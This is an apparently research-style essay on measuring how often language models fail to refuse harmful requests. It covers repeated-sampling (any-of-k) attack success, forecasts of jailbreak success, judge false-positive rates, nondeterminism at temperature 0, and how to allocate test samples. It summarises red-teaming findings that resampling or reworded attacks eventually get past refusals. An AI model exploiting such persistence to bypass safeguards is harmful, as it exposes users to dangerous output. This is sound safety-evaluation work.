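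With ordinary prompts, the chance of at least one non-refusal can grow much more slowly still. A Beta distribution with α = 0.05 and β = 0.61 roughly matches Broadwater and Broadwater's three figures for Qwen: an average of 7.5%, an any-of-5 rate of 14% and an any-of-150 rate of 27%. With those parameters, 1,000 attempts would raise the rate to only about 34%. This is a rough fit to summary figures, but it shows that the rate doesn't have to rise steeply.

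### How well the forecasts did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used 100 randomly chosen attempts per request to try to predict how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

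Their preferred version of SABER takes the measured any-of-n rate as its starting point and uses the fit only for α:

forecast = 1 − (1 − measured any-of-n rate) × (n/k)^α

The baseline put each request's observed share of successes, s/n, into the formula for a single prompt. This treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed, so the baseline's predictions tend to be too low. On average, the baseline was off by 12.04 percentage points and SABER by 1.66. In SABER's worst case, the true rate was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5% and the baseline predicted 67.0%.

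They also used the method in reverse, to estimate how many attempts per request are needed to reach a 95% success rate. In the three cases they report, the estimates from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, against true values of 484, 320 and 223. That is accurate enough for a tester to judge whether hundreds or thousands of attempts are needed.

These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but each attempt in the experiment also used a newly altered version of the request. The p in these fits is therefore an average over different wordings, and the fitted α and β don't apply to repeated sampling of one unchanged prompt.

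The curves can also cross. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a higher success rate than another on the first attempt, but the other overtook it by the fifteenth. In the fitted distributions, the first method had an average p of about 27%, mostly because it succeeded nearly every time on some requests, while many others had p close to zero. The second method's average was only about 15%, but it overtook the first because fewer requests had p close to zero. By 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the second on 93%. Rankings of models can change in the same way, as Beyer and colleagues' did, so a comparison based on one answer per prompt may not hold for persistent users.

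### Whether p follows a Beta distribution

There is no theoretical reason for p to follow a Beta distribution exactly. Feng and colleagues checked the fit for their 12 combinations, and nine passed. The other three mostly had too many requests near p = 0 or p = 1.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a longer extrapolation, with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt on two Qwen2.5 models, using 400 AdvBench requests with random alterations. It compared SABER's Beta distribution with an alternative in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, so fewer prompts have a p extremely close to zero. Both distributions were fitted to the first 100 attempts. Beyond that range, the Beta forecast of the share of prompts still refused was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger, while the alternative was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both.

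For the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. So the Beta distribution seems adequate for modest extrapolation but less reliable further out. Biroli also found that the curve kept getting steeper as attempts increased, so it did not follow a fixed power law. If that is typical, SABER will tend to underestimate the any-of-k rate for large k. Consistent with this, nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 main forecasts were too low.

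If the Beta distribution has the wrong shape, collecting more answers won't correct the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the forecast approaches the rate implied by the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true rate for a particular list of prompts.

### Prompts that may never succeed

A Beta distribution assigns no prompts a p of exactly 0, so it predicts that every prompt will get a non-refusal given enough attempts. That may be wrong for a real product, where a filter could block a request before it reaches the model, or top-p sampling could remove every token that leads to an answer.

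Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share of the prompts, π, can never succeed. The rest follow a Beta distribution, so the any-of-k rate levels off at 1 − π. The difficulty is estimating π. The two sets of assumptions below, both invented, give similar rates up to 100 attempts:

| Attempts per prompt | No prompts at p = 0; α = 0.4, β = 4 | 20% of prompts at p = 0; α = 0.9, β = 7 for the rest |
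|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 44% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 79% |

After 1,000 attempts they differ by 10 percentage points, and in the long run one reaches 100% while the other stops at 80%. A tester who saw the curve only up to 100 attempts would struggle to choose between them.

Allowing for such prompts may not be enough either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a similar extension because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. The extension put the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 attempts at 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, but the measured shares were 67.0%, 22.0% and 15.0%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, a pattern that a single Beta distribution couldn't capture. The paper sensibly draws no conclusions about more than 100 attempts.

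In Biroli's experiment, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts under the stricter ways of labelling answers. Some of them may have p = 0, but a p of one in 100,000 would usually give the same result.

### Attempts that affect each other

All these forecasts build on the any-of-k formula, so they assume that attempts are independent and that p is fixed. A person who learns from each refusal and rewords the request may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts can also help less than the formula predicts if the software reuses a stored answer or the same random seed, because the second attempt may then reproduce the first.

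A provider can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending any account that sends 10 harmful requests. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, a user with one account who keeps repeating a prompt would then have a 41% chance of getting at least one non-refusal, compared with 89% for 1,000 attempts. Users could get around this limit by opening more accounts or by dividing the attempts among several people. If 1,000 people each send the same prompt once, the chance that at least one of them gets a non-refusal is the same as if one person sends it 1,000 times.

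The judge matters too, because a small chance of wrongly labelling a refusal as a success also adds up over many attempts.

### What a run of refusals proves

A tester who samples 100 answers and gets 100 refusals has shown that p is probably small, but not that it is zero. The usual way to say how small is to find the value of p that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

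For n = 100 this gives p = 0.0295, or about 3%. This value is a 95% upper bound because any larger p would produce at least one non-refusal more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3/n.

| Answers, all refusals | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The true p may be far below this bound. But if p were 3%, the next 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one non-refusal, so 100 refusals in a row don't rule out a non-refusal in the next 100 attempts.

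The bound is much tighter for the average over a whole benchmark. If a model refuses all 100 attempts at each of 100 prompts, the 10,000 refusals give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the average sampled rate. One prompt could still have a p of 3%, because the average would be 0.03% if the other 99 were at zero.

In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests, Qwen had no failures in five answers on 4,923 of the AIR-Bench prompts, but 790 of these prompts (16.0%) failed at least once in a later run of 150 answers per prompt. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 out of 5,610 (3.8%) did. Some of these failures may be labelling errors, since the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a 200-answer sample. The average failure rate hardly changed for either model, so five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to find which prompts could fail.

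Among prompts that a model refused all five times, some were more likely than others to fail with further sampling. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the five-answer results to estimate this risk from each prompt's wording and meaning. Of the tenth of Qwen's five-refusal prompts that the predictor ranked as riskiest, 40.8% later failed. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Five refusals are therefore weaker evidence that a model will keep refusing a prompt if it has already failed on similar ones.

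If a model refuses every attempt, that result also applies only to the settings the tester used. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that sampling more answers, and more varied ones, exposed more failures.

### Rare answers across many different requests

A developer preparing to release a model has a related problem. A popular service receives an enormous number of requests, mostly different from one another, and a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The chance of at least one harmful answer across all the requests is

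1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying over all the requests. A million requests with a p of one in a million each would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare outputs from a small test. They had a model write many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and calculated the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each. They then used the riskiest requests in a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one.

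The method assumes that the highest p rises with the number of requests, and that each tenfold increase in requests divides −log p by about the same factor. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method forecasts a highest p of 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values of p in the sample.

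Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is useful for spotting a risk that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the margin of error is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

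Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact text, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled at least 100 answers per request and checked whether each contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests and later requests come from the same source. A trial with ordinary users might satisfy this assumption for ordinary use, but people trying to get around a model's refusals can change their requests in response to its answers.

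## Apparent instability caused by hardware and judges

A label can change because the hardware rounded a number differently or because the judge gave a different verdict on the same words. The any-of-k formula nevertheless counts every non-refusal label as the model's behavior. Rounding differences and judge errors can both make a model look less consistent than it is, and judge errors can also make it look less safe.

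### Why temperature 0 doesn't always give the same answer

Computers store a language model's numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

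Someone who resends a prompt may get very slightly different token probabilities because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. To keep the chip busy, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. People often blame the hardware's parallel processors for finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical.

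Under greedy decoding, such a small difference changes the output only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities. A tiny rounding error can swap the order of "Sorry" and "The" if their probabilities are 0.4001 and 0.3999, but not if they are 0.6 and 0.3. After a swap, the model continues from different text, and the two answers may end up very different.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. The lab then switched to batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

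The noise also depends on the token's probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the noise was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. This fits how raw scores are converted into probabilities. A small change in a token's raw score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much, and that factor is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Two tokens in a near tie can't both have probabilities close to 1, so near ties tend to occur where the noise is largest.

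Commercial services can also give different answers to the same prompt. In an appendix to *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

### How often rounding changes a refusal

Most of these differences shouldn't affect a refusal score. The opening usually settles whether an ordinary chat model refuses, and a change at the 103rd token comes long after that. To turn a refusal into compliance, rounding would normally have to hit a near tie between a refusing and a complying token within the first few tokens. (A reasoning model may be more exposed, since a near tie anywhere in its chain of thought could matter.)

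Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batch size by running the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. On three small models, the safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons. Kadadekar read 63 of these apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer missed. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. Although this figure depends on a single reviewer's judgement, it suggests that scoring errors caused more of the apparent changes than rounding did.

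A further run supports the batch-size explanation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. With the standard software, 22 labels changed again, while with batch-invariant software none changed and the answers were identical word for word.

Rounding also doesn't reliably make models less safe. Using automatic labels, Kadadekar counted 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance across 15 models. Between zero and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model.

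The speculative decoding that Zhang and colleagues studied could also change answers. At temperature 0, a strict check accepts a token drafted by the small model only if the large one would have chosen it, so any differences should come from rounding. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested three pairs of models on 953 prompts each, covering safety and general ability. The text differed from the large model's own answer in 267 of 2,859 cases, but the safety label changed in only 10. Refusal rates on AdvBench requests were 79%, 97% and 98%, the same with and without the drafting model.

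Kadadekar also replaced one drafting model with a version trained to prefer harmful answers. By itself, this version refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original. Yet the combined system gave the same 4,006 answers with either drafter, as it should if the check works. Zhang and colleagues found weaker safety with relaxed checks, so the two results don't conflict.

Kadadekar concludes that speculative decoding made no detectable difference to safety at temperature 0. For a single pair of models, though, the test could have missed a difference of up to about 8 percentage points. The 10 changed labels are better evidence that the effect is small. The large models in these matched comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger systems.

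These rates are far below those in Larsen's test, where 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label at temperature 0. Part of the gap comes from the judge, and part comes from the counting, since one differing label among five answers counted as a flip.

At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same answer in all five runs for 643 of the 876 prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did for 154. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 1 of those Llama prompts and 9 of those Qwen prompts. So at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips came from the judge alone.

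The true number is probably higher, because the judge could also change its verdict on answers that differ by a word or two. If it did so as often on all 876 prompts as on those 154, the judge would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips but only one or two of Llama's roughly 45. This is a rough guess, since prompts with identical answers may be unusual in other ways.

Rounding can switch the model between a refusing and a complying opening only if the two have nearly equal probabilities. So even when a flip comes purely from rounding, users who get sampled answers to that prompt will probably see some refusals and some non-refusals.

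### What judge errors do to an average

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of real refusals that it wrongly labels as non-refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on a score that uses one answer per prompt:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

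Suppose a model's true non-refusal rate is 2% and the judge detects 90% of non-refusals. With a false positive rate of 1%, the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 1% × 98%, or about 2.8%. With a false positive rate of 5%, it is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. False positives matter most for models that refuse nearly everything, because almost all of their answers are refusals that the judge could misclassify.

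The judge's errors can also make two equally safe models appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's mistakes are mostly missed attacks on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so knowing its overall accuracy isn't enough to compare them.

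### How the errors build up with repeated sampling

Extra samples don't change the expected average if the judge's error rates stay the same, but they can greatly inflate an any-of-k rate. If a model always refuses and the judge has an FPR of 1% with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm on a prompt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, in 10 samples and 63% in 100. With 100 samples, the test would therefore wrongly count most prompts as ones where repeated attempts got past the model.

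A real judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model often refuses a prompt in nearly the same words each time. A judge that misclassifies one of those refusals will probably misclassify the next. The table compares three ways a judge could average an FPR of 1% on a model that always refuses.

| How the judge errs | Prompts flagged after 1 sample | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
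| 1% chance on every answer | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Half the time on 2% of prompts, never on the rest | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Every time on 1% of prompts, never on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated errors therefore distort the any-of-k rate less, but they are harder to notice, because a prompt that the judge misreads every time looks like one that the model always answers. Sampling at a higher temperature probably moves a test towards the top row, since more varied refusals give the judge more chances to misread an unfamiliar one.

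A judge's false positives are a serious problem for claims about rare non-refusals. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.7% and independent errors would produce Nguyen and colleagues' any-of-100 rate of 50% even for a model that never complied. Their finding may still be right, but such a result is strong evidence about the model only if the judge's errors are very rare.

Beyer and colleagues checked whether judge errors could explain their finding that repeated sampling raised attack success. Two people graded 400 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful. They confirmed 59% of the greedy answers. Among sampled answers, they graded only those where the judge had flagged no other answer to the same prompt. These seemed most likely to be mistakes, and the graders confirmed 54% of them.

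A lone flag among many samples was only slightly less trustworthy than a flag on a greedy answer, though neither was very reliable. Beyer and colleagues corrected their success rates for the judge's errors. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the single-answer rate fell from 32% to 25%, while the any-of-50 rate fell only from 65% to 62%. The any-of-50 rate fell less because the judge had flagged several answers to most of the successful prompts and was unlikely to be wrong about all of them. This assumes the errors were at least partly independent. If the judge had misread the same kind of answer each time, the correction would be too small.

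There is good evidence that judges repeat each other's mistakes. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on those answers. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so a panel of judges wouldn't have fixed the problem.

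The comparison with a coin flip shouldn't be applied to refusal tests in general. The first judge had filtered out answers it classified as harmless, which would include most plain refusals, so the other judges scored mainly difficult cases. Many of the answers also came from attacks that distort a model's output. But a tester who samples hundreds of answers and counts any flagged one also selects for such difficult cases.

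### Judging one answer ten times

Monteuuis and colleagues tested how much a judge's own temperature matters. They used four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. Each judge gave repeated verdicts, and an attack counted as a success only if all of them were "harmful".

With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one. At temperature 1.0, requiring all ten lowered the rate by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop from 86% to 32%.

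The strict rule exaggerates the judge's inconsistency. If a judge labels an answer harmful 90% of the time, all ten verdicts agree only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If this were true of every answer in the 86%, about 30% would remain, close to the 32% that Monteuuis and colleagues observed. A judge whose verdict differs one time in ten is therefore enough to explain most of the largest drop. Under an any-of-ten rule, the same randomness would raise the success rate.

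The exact figures are also uncertain because the test was small. Monteuuis and colleagues describe an evaluation set of 10 prompts, where one changed label moves the rate by 10 points. (An appendix gives the number as 1,000, but the prompts came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones.)

The result at temperature 0 is what one would expect from giving a deterministic judge the same text ten times. It doesn't show whether the verdict was right or how the model would respond if asked again. A tester can measure the judge's consistency by judging one answer ten times, and the combined variation of the model and the judge by sampling ten new answers and judging each once. The tester needs both measurements to tell how much of the variation comes from the model.

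### Reducing the errors

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is free and removes most of the random variation in its labels. Larsen left Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels on identical answers. A tester can also label each distinct text once and reuse that label whenever the text recurs, which would have eliminated those 9 flips.

A deterministic judge can still produce many flips, because two slightly different answers may fall on opposite sides of its dividing line. Larsen also judged the Llama 3.1 8B answers with a larger Llama model at temperature 0, and the flip rate was 32%, compared with 27.3% under Claude. Across the two models that both judges labelled, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge noise, because the filter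 also removes borderline answers that the model really did vary on, and keeps any errors that both judges share.

Testers who run a model themselves can remove the rounding differences with batch-invariant software, though it is slower. In a trial by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. People who test a commercial service generally can't choose how the provider runs it, but they can repeat the greedy test a few times to see how often the labels change.

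Human review is most useful for answers that the judge has flagged as non-refusals, because there are usually few of them. If all 10,000 sampled answers are refusals and the judge has a false positive rate of 1%, a person has to read only about 100 of them. For an any-of-k rate, the reviewer can stop at the first confirmed non-refusal for each prompt. Reviewing only flagged answers won't find non-refusals that the judge missed, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If nobody can review every flagged answer, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

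Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, an error that was rare with other models. Once a tester knows both error rates for a model, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true average:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

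In the earlier example with an FPR of 5%, this correction turns the measured 6.7% back into 2%. It works well only if the tester knows the FPR accurately, which is hard when the true rate is also low. If the FPR were really 6%, it would give 0.8%. Showing that a judge's FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human-checked refusals with no false alarms, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a run of refusals. Even at an FPR of 0.1%, independent errors would wrongly flag about 10% of always-refused prompts at least once if each were sampled 100 times.

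## Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the figure to report

A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. Using more prompts gives a better measure of how often the model fails to refuse overall, while repeating prompts shows more about how it responds to each one.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Suppose the tester draws n prompts at random from a large pool and samples k answers to each. The measured average will differ from the pool's true average, partly because of which prompts the tester happened to draw and partly because of which answers the model happened to give. Its variance is

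variance = V/n + W/(nk)

where V is the variance of p between prompts and W is the mean of p(1 − p), which reflects how unpredictable a single answer is. Extra prompts reduce both terms. Extra answers per prompt reduce only W/(nk).

The table shows five ways to allocate 1,000 answers in a large pool with the same mix as the earlier 100-prompt example. In this pool, 80% of prompts have p = 0, 12% have 0.05, 5% have 0.3 and 3% have 0.9. The true average is 4.8%, V is 0.0268 and W is 0.0189. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the chance error in the average.

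| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error of the average | Chance of a non-refusal on a prompt with p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points | 5% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.9 points | 10% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.2 points | 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 points | 40% |
| 20 | 50 | 3.7 points | 92% |

One answer to each of 1,000 prompts is clearly best for estimating the average. With only 100 prompts, the standard error would still be 1.6 points even with unlimited answers to each, because the tester might have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of prompts.

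A tester who treats ten answers to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results will calculate a standard error of 0.7 points when the real one is 1.7. The simplest fix is to average the answers to each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of prompts.

If the tester cares only about one fixed list of prompts, the V/n term disappears. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts then give a standard error of 0.4 points. Repeats are more useful here because the list can't grow. The ability tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking* mostly fit this pattern. Artificial Analysis, which published it, runs a 40-question science test five times but runs its 1,000-question and 3,000-question tests once.

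New prompts also cost money to write and check. If each one costs c times as much as generating and judging an answer, a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate with about √(c × W/V) answers per prompt. For the pool above, c = 20 gives about four. If a long list of prompts already exists, c is close to zero, and the tester should use every prompt once before repeating any.

### Finding prompts that fail only sometimes

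If a model has a probability p = 0.05 of not refusing a prompt each time it answers, a tester who samples one answer will see a refusal 95% of the time, and a tester who samples ten will see only refusals 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one non-refusal, a tester needs about 3/p answers, which is 59 for p = 0.05 and 299 for p = 0.01.

If the total number of answers is fixed, using more prompts finds failures on more of them than repeating each prompt does. In the pool above, one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would produce non-refusals on about 48 different prompts, while ten answers to each of 100 would do so on about 13. A developer who wants a varied collection of failures to train against should probably use more prompts. Repeats are necessary for questions about a particular prompt, such as whether the model nearly always refuses it or whether one of the 48 failures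 would happen again.

A sensible compromise is to sample one answer to every prompt, then perhaps 50 more to each prompt that failed. The estimate of p for each of these selected prompts should use only the new answers, because the tester chose the prompts for having failed, and counting the first answer would bias the estimate upward. In the example, all 48 selected prompts gave a non-refusal the first time, but their average p is only about 0.61.

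The 952 prompts that the model refused in the first stage have an average p of only about 0.02, but there are so many of them that they account for 39% of the pool's expected non-refusals. Treating them as always refused would give a pool average of 2.9% instead of 4.8%. To avoid this, the tester can also resample a random tenth of the refused prompts and count each of those results ten times.

Larsen estimated how quickly repeated requests succeed, using only the 454 combinations of a model and a prompt in which at least one of 20 answers fully complied. For half of these, Larsen expected compliance within about two requests. They made up 13% of the 3,504 combinations in the experiment, and the rest produced no full compliance in 20 answers. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many requests someone would need with a harmful prompt chosen at random.

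The estimate may be too low even for those 454 if it comes from the same 20 answers, as it seems to. A prompt with a true compliance rate of 1% that happened to succeed once in 20 attempts would appear to have a rate of 5%, so the expected number of requests would be estimated at 20 instead of 100.

Stopping at the first non-refusal is a good way to save money when the only question is whether a prompt can fail. But it causes a similar error if the tester then estimates p as one divided by the number of attempts. For a prompt with p = 0.05, that estimate averages about 0.16.

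### What the published sample sizes are for

Larsen recommends one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when combining several temperatures. Larsen based this advice on how often the most common label in a small sample matched a "ground truth" label. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, with five answers per prompt at each temperature.

| Temperature | Agreement with one answer | Agreement with three answers |
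|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The ground truth at each temperature is the most common label among the five answers at that temperature, so at T = 0 one greedy answer is compared with a set of greedy answers that includes it. The 98.7% agreement therefore shows that greedy decoding gives repeatable labels, but not that one greedy answer is an almost perfect guide to the model's behaviour. Comparing the labels at T = 0 with those at T = 1.0 in Larsen's data could show how well greedy labels predict sampled ones.

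A majority label is also the wrong target for anyone interested in occasional non-refusals. If p, the probability of a non-refusal, is 0.3, the correct majority label is "refusal". A majority vote would give that label 78% of the time with three answers and 97% of the time with 21. The test would look more reliable as the number of answers grew, but three in ten users would still get a non-refusal. Larsen's sample sizes suit a tester who wants to know how a model usually responds to each prompt, but they don't show how many answers it takes to measure p.

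Broadwater tried to estimate failure probabilities and found that going beyond about 20 to 50 answers per prompt added little precision. This follows from the variance formula. With 90 prompts from the example pool, the standard error of the average is 1.92 points with three answers per prompt, 1.76 with 20, 1.74 with 50 and 1.73 with an unlimited number. So even 20 answers per prompt is more than is needed to estimate the average, and the money would be better spent on more prompts.

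Fifty answers may be too few to estimate p for an individual prompt. If p is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.03, which is more than half of p.

Broadwater also suggests that testers could stop sampling once the estimates settle down. I would be careful about doing this prompt by prompt. If p = 0.05, the first 20 answers are all refusals 36% of the time, so the running estimate stays at zero and looks stable even though it is wrong. Testers can avoid this problem by using a fixed number of answers, chosen to detect the smallest p that matters.

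### What repeated sampling costs

Small models are so cheap to run that cost is hardly a reason to take only one answer per prompt. Broadwater estimated that each answer used about 900 tokens and each judgement about another 900. For 225 prompts, that came to about $0.06 per model with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50, or less than a hundredth of a cent per answer.

The best current models cost far more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If, as Broadwater assumes, each answer uses 600 input tokens and 300 output tokens, it costs about 1.7 cents before any judging. Sending all 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 once would cost about $96, and sending them ten times about $960. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, billed at the output price,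 the ten-answer test would cost about $5,500.

A developer can afford that before a major release, but a small research group comparing 20 such models might not be able to. Human checks of the judge's labels could easily cost more than generating the answers, especially in a test for very rare non-refusals.

Broadwater weighs these costs against the failures that a test might predict, using the formula

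expected incidents = Q × p

where Q is the number of requests and p is the average failure rate. For 100,000 requests, this gives 19,504 incidents for Gemma 3N E4B and 7,821 for GPT-OSS 20B. Counting only answers with harmful content, it gives 5,361 and 1,262. The choice of what to count therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 3.6 for Gemma and 6.2 for GPT-OSS.

The choice of Q matters even more. The failure rates come from harmful test prompts, so Q should count only requests like those. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, the Gemma forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 19,504 failures to about 20, plus any failures on other requests. Most public forecasts of this kind would need a good estimate of how often users make harmful requests, and usually only the provider has one.

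The expected number of incidents doesn't depend on whether the answers are independent, because expected values add up either way. Although Broadwater notes that the formula assumes independent answers, it doesn't need to. Dependence does affect how far the actual number is likely to be from the expected one. If a single popular prompt gets past the model, for example, the incidents may come in large clusters.

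### Which temperature to test

To predict what users will get, a tester should use the same temperature as those users. Some models accept only one temperature. Xie and colleagues found that two OpenAI models accepted only 1.0. When the temperature can be changed, developers often recommend a setting, and a tester should have a good reason to depart from it.

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for other models, unless the developer specifies something else. That is reasonable for measuring the performance of commercial services. A refusal test with the same rule would compare sampled answers from reasoning models with greedy answers from the rest, so part of any gap between the two groups could come from the difference in decoding.

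Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose its temperature, so a test should cover the recommended temperature and at least one higher one. It should report gibberish separately from coherent non-refusals.

Other settings can matter more than temperature. In *Proprietary Problems*, the networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models against attacks. Turning on reasoning, with everything else the same, lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harm. A test through the programming interface without those instructions would not measure that improvement.

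Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because the labels vary least there. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't make a product safe. If the greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, a product that runs at temperature 0 will give that answer to nearly every user who sends the prompt, whereas with sampling the model would refuse some of them.

### Where greedy decoding is the better choice

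Greedy decoding suits regression tests, in which a developer runs the same prompts before and after a change to a model. If the developer instead samples one answer to each of 1,000 fixed prompts from the example pool, the standard error is about 0.4 points for each score and about 0.6 for the difference between two scores. A real change of half a point would be hard to distinguish from this sampling noise. Greedy scores have almost no such noise, so even a handful of changed labels is worth investigating.

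The drawback is that p can rise while the greedy answer stays the same. Developers who can see their model's token probabilities can check for this by adding up the probabilities of known refusing tokens at the start of the answer. In the earlier example with five possible openings, this total falls from 0.92 to 0.65 after the attack, even though "Sorry" remains the top token. The check needs only one step of generation per prompt and no random draws. It works only where the first token mostly determines whether the model refuses, so it wouldn't help much with reasoning models.

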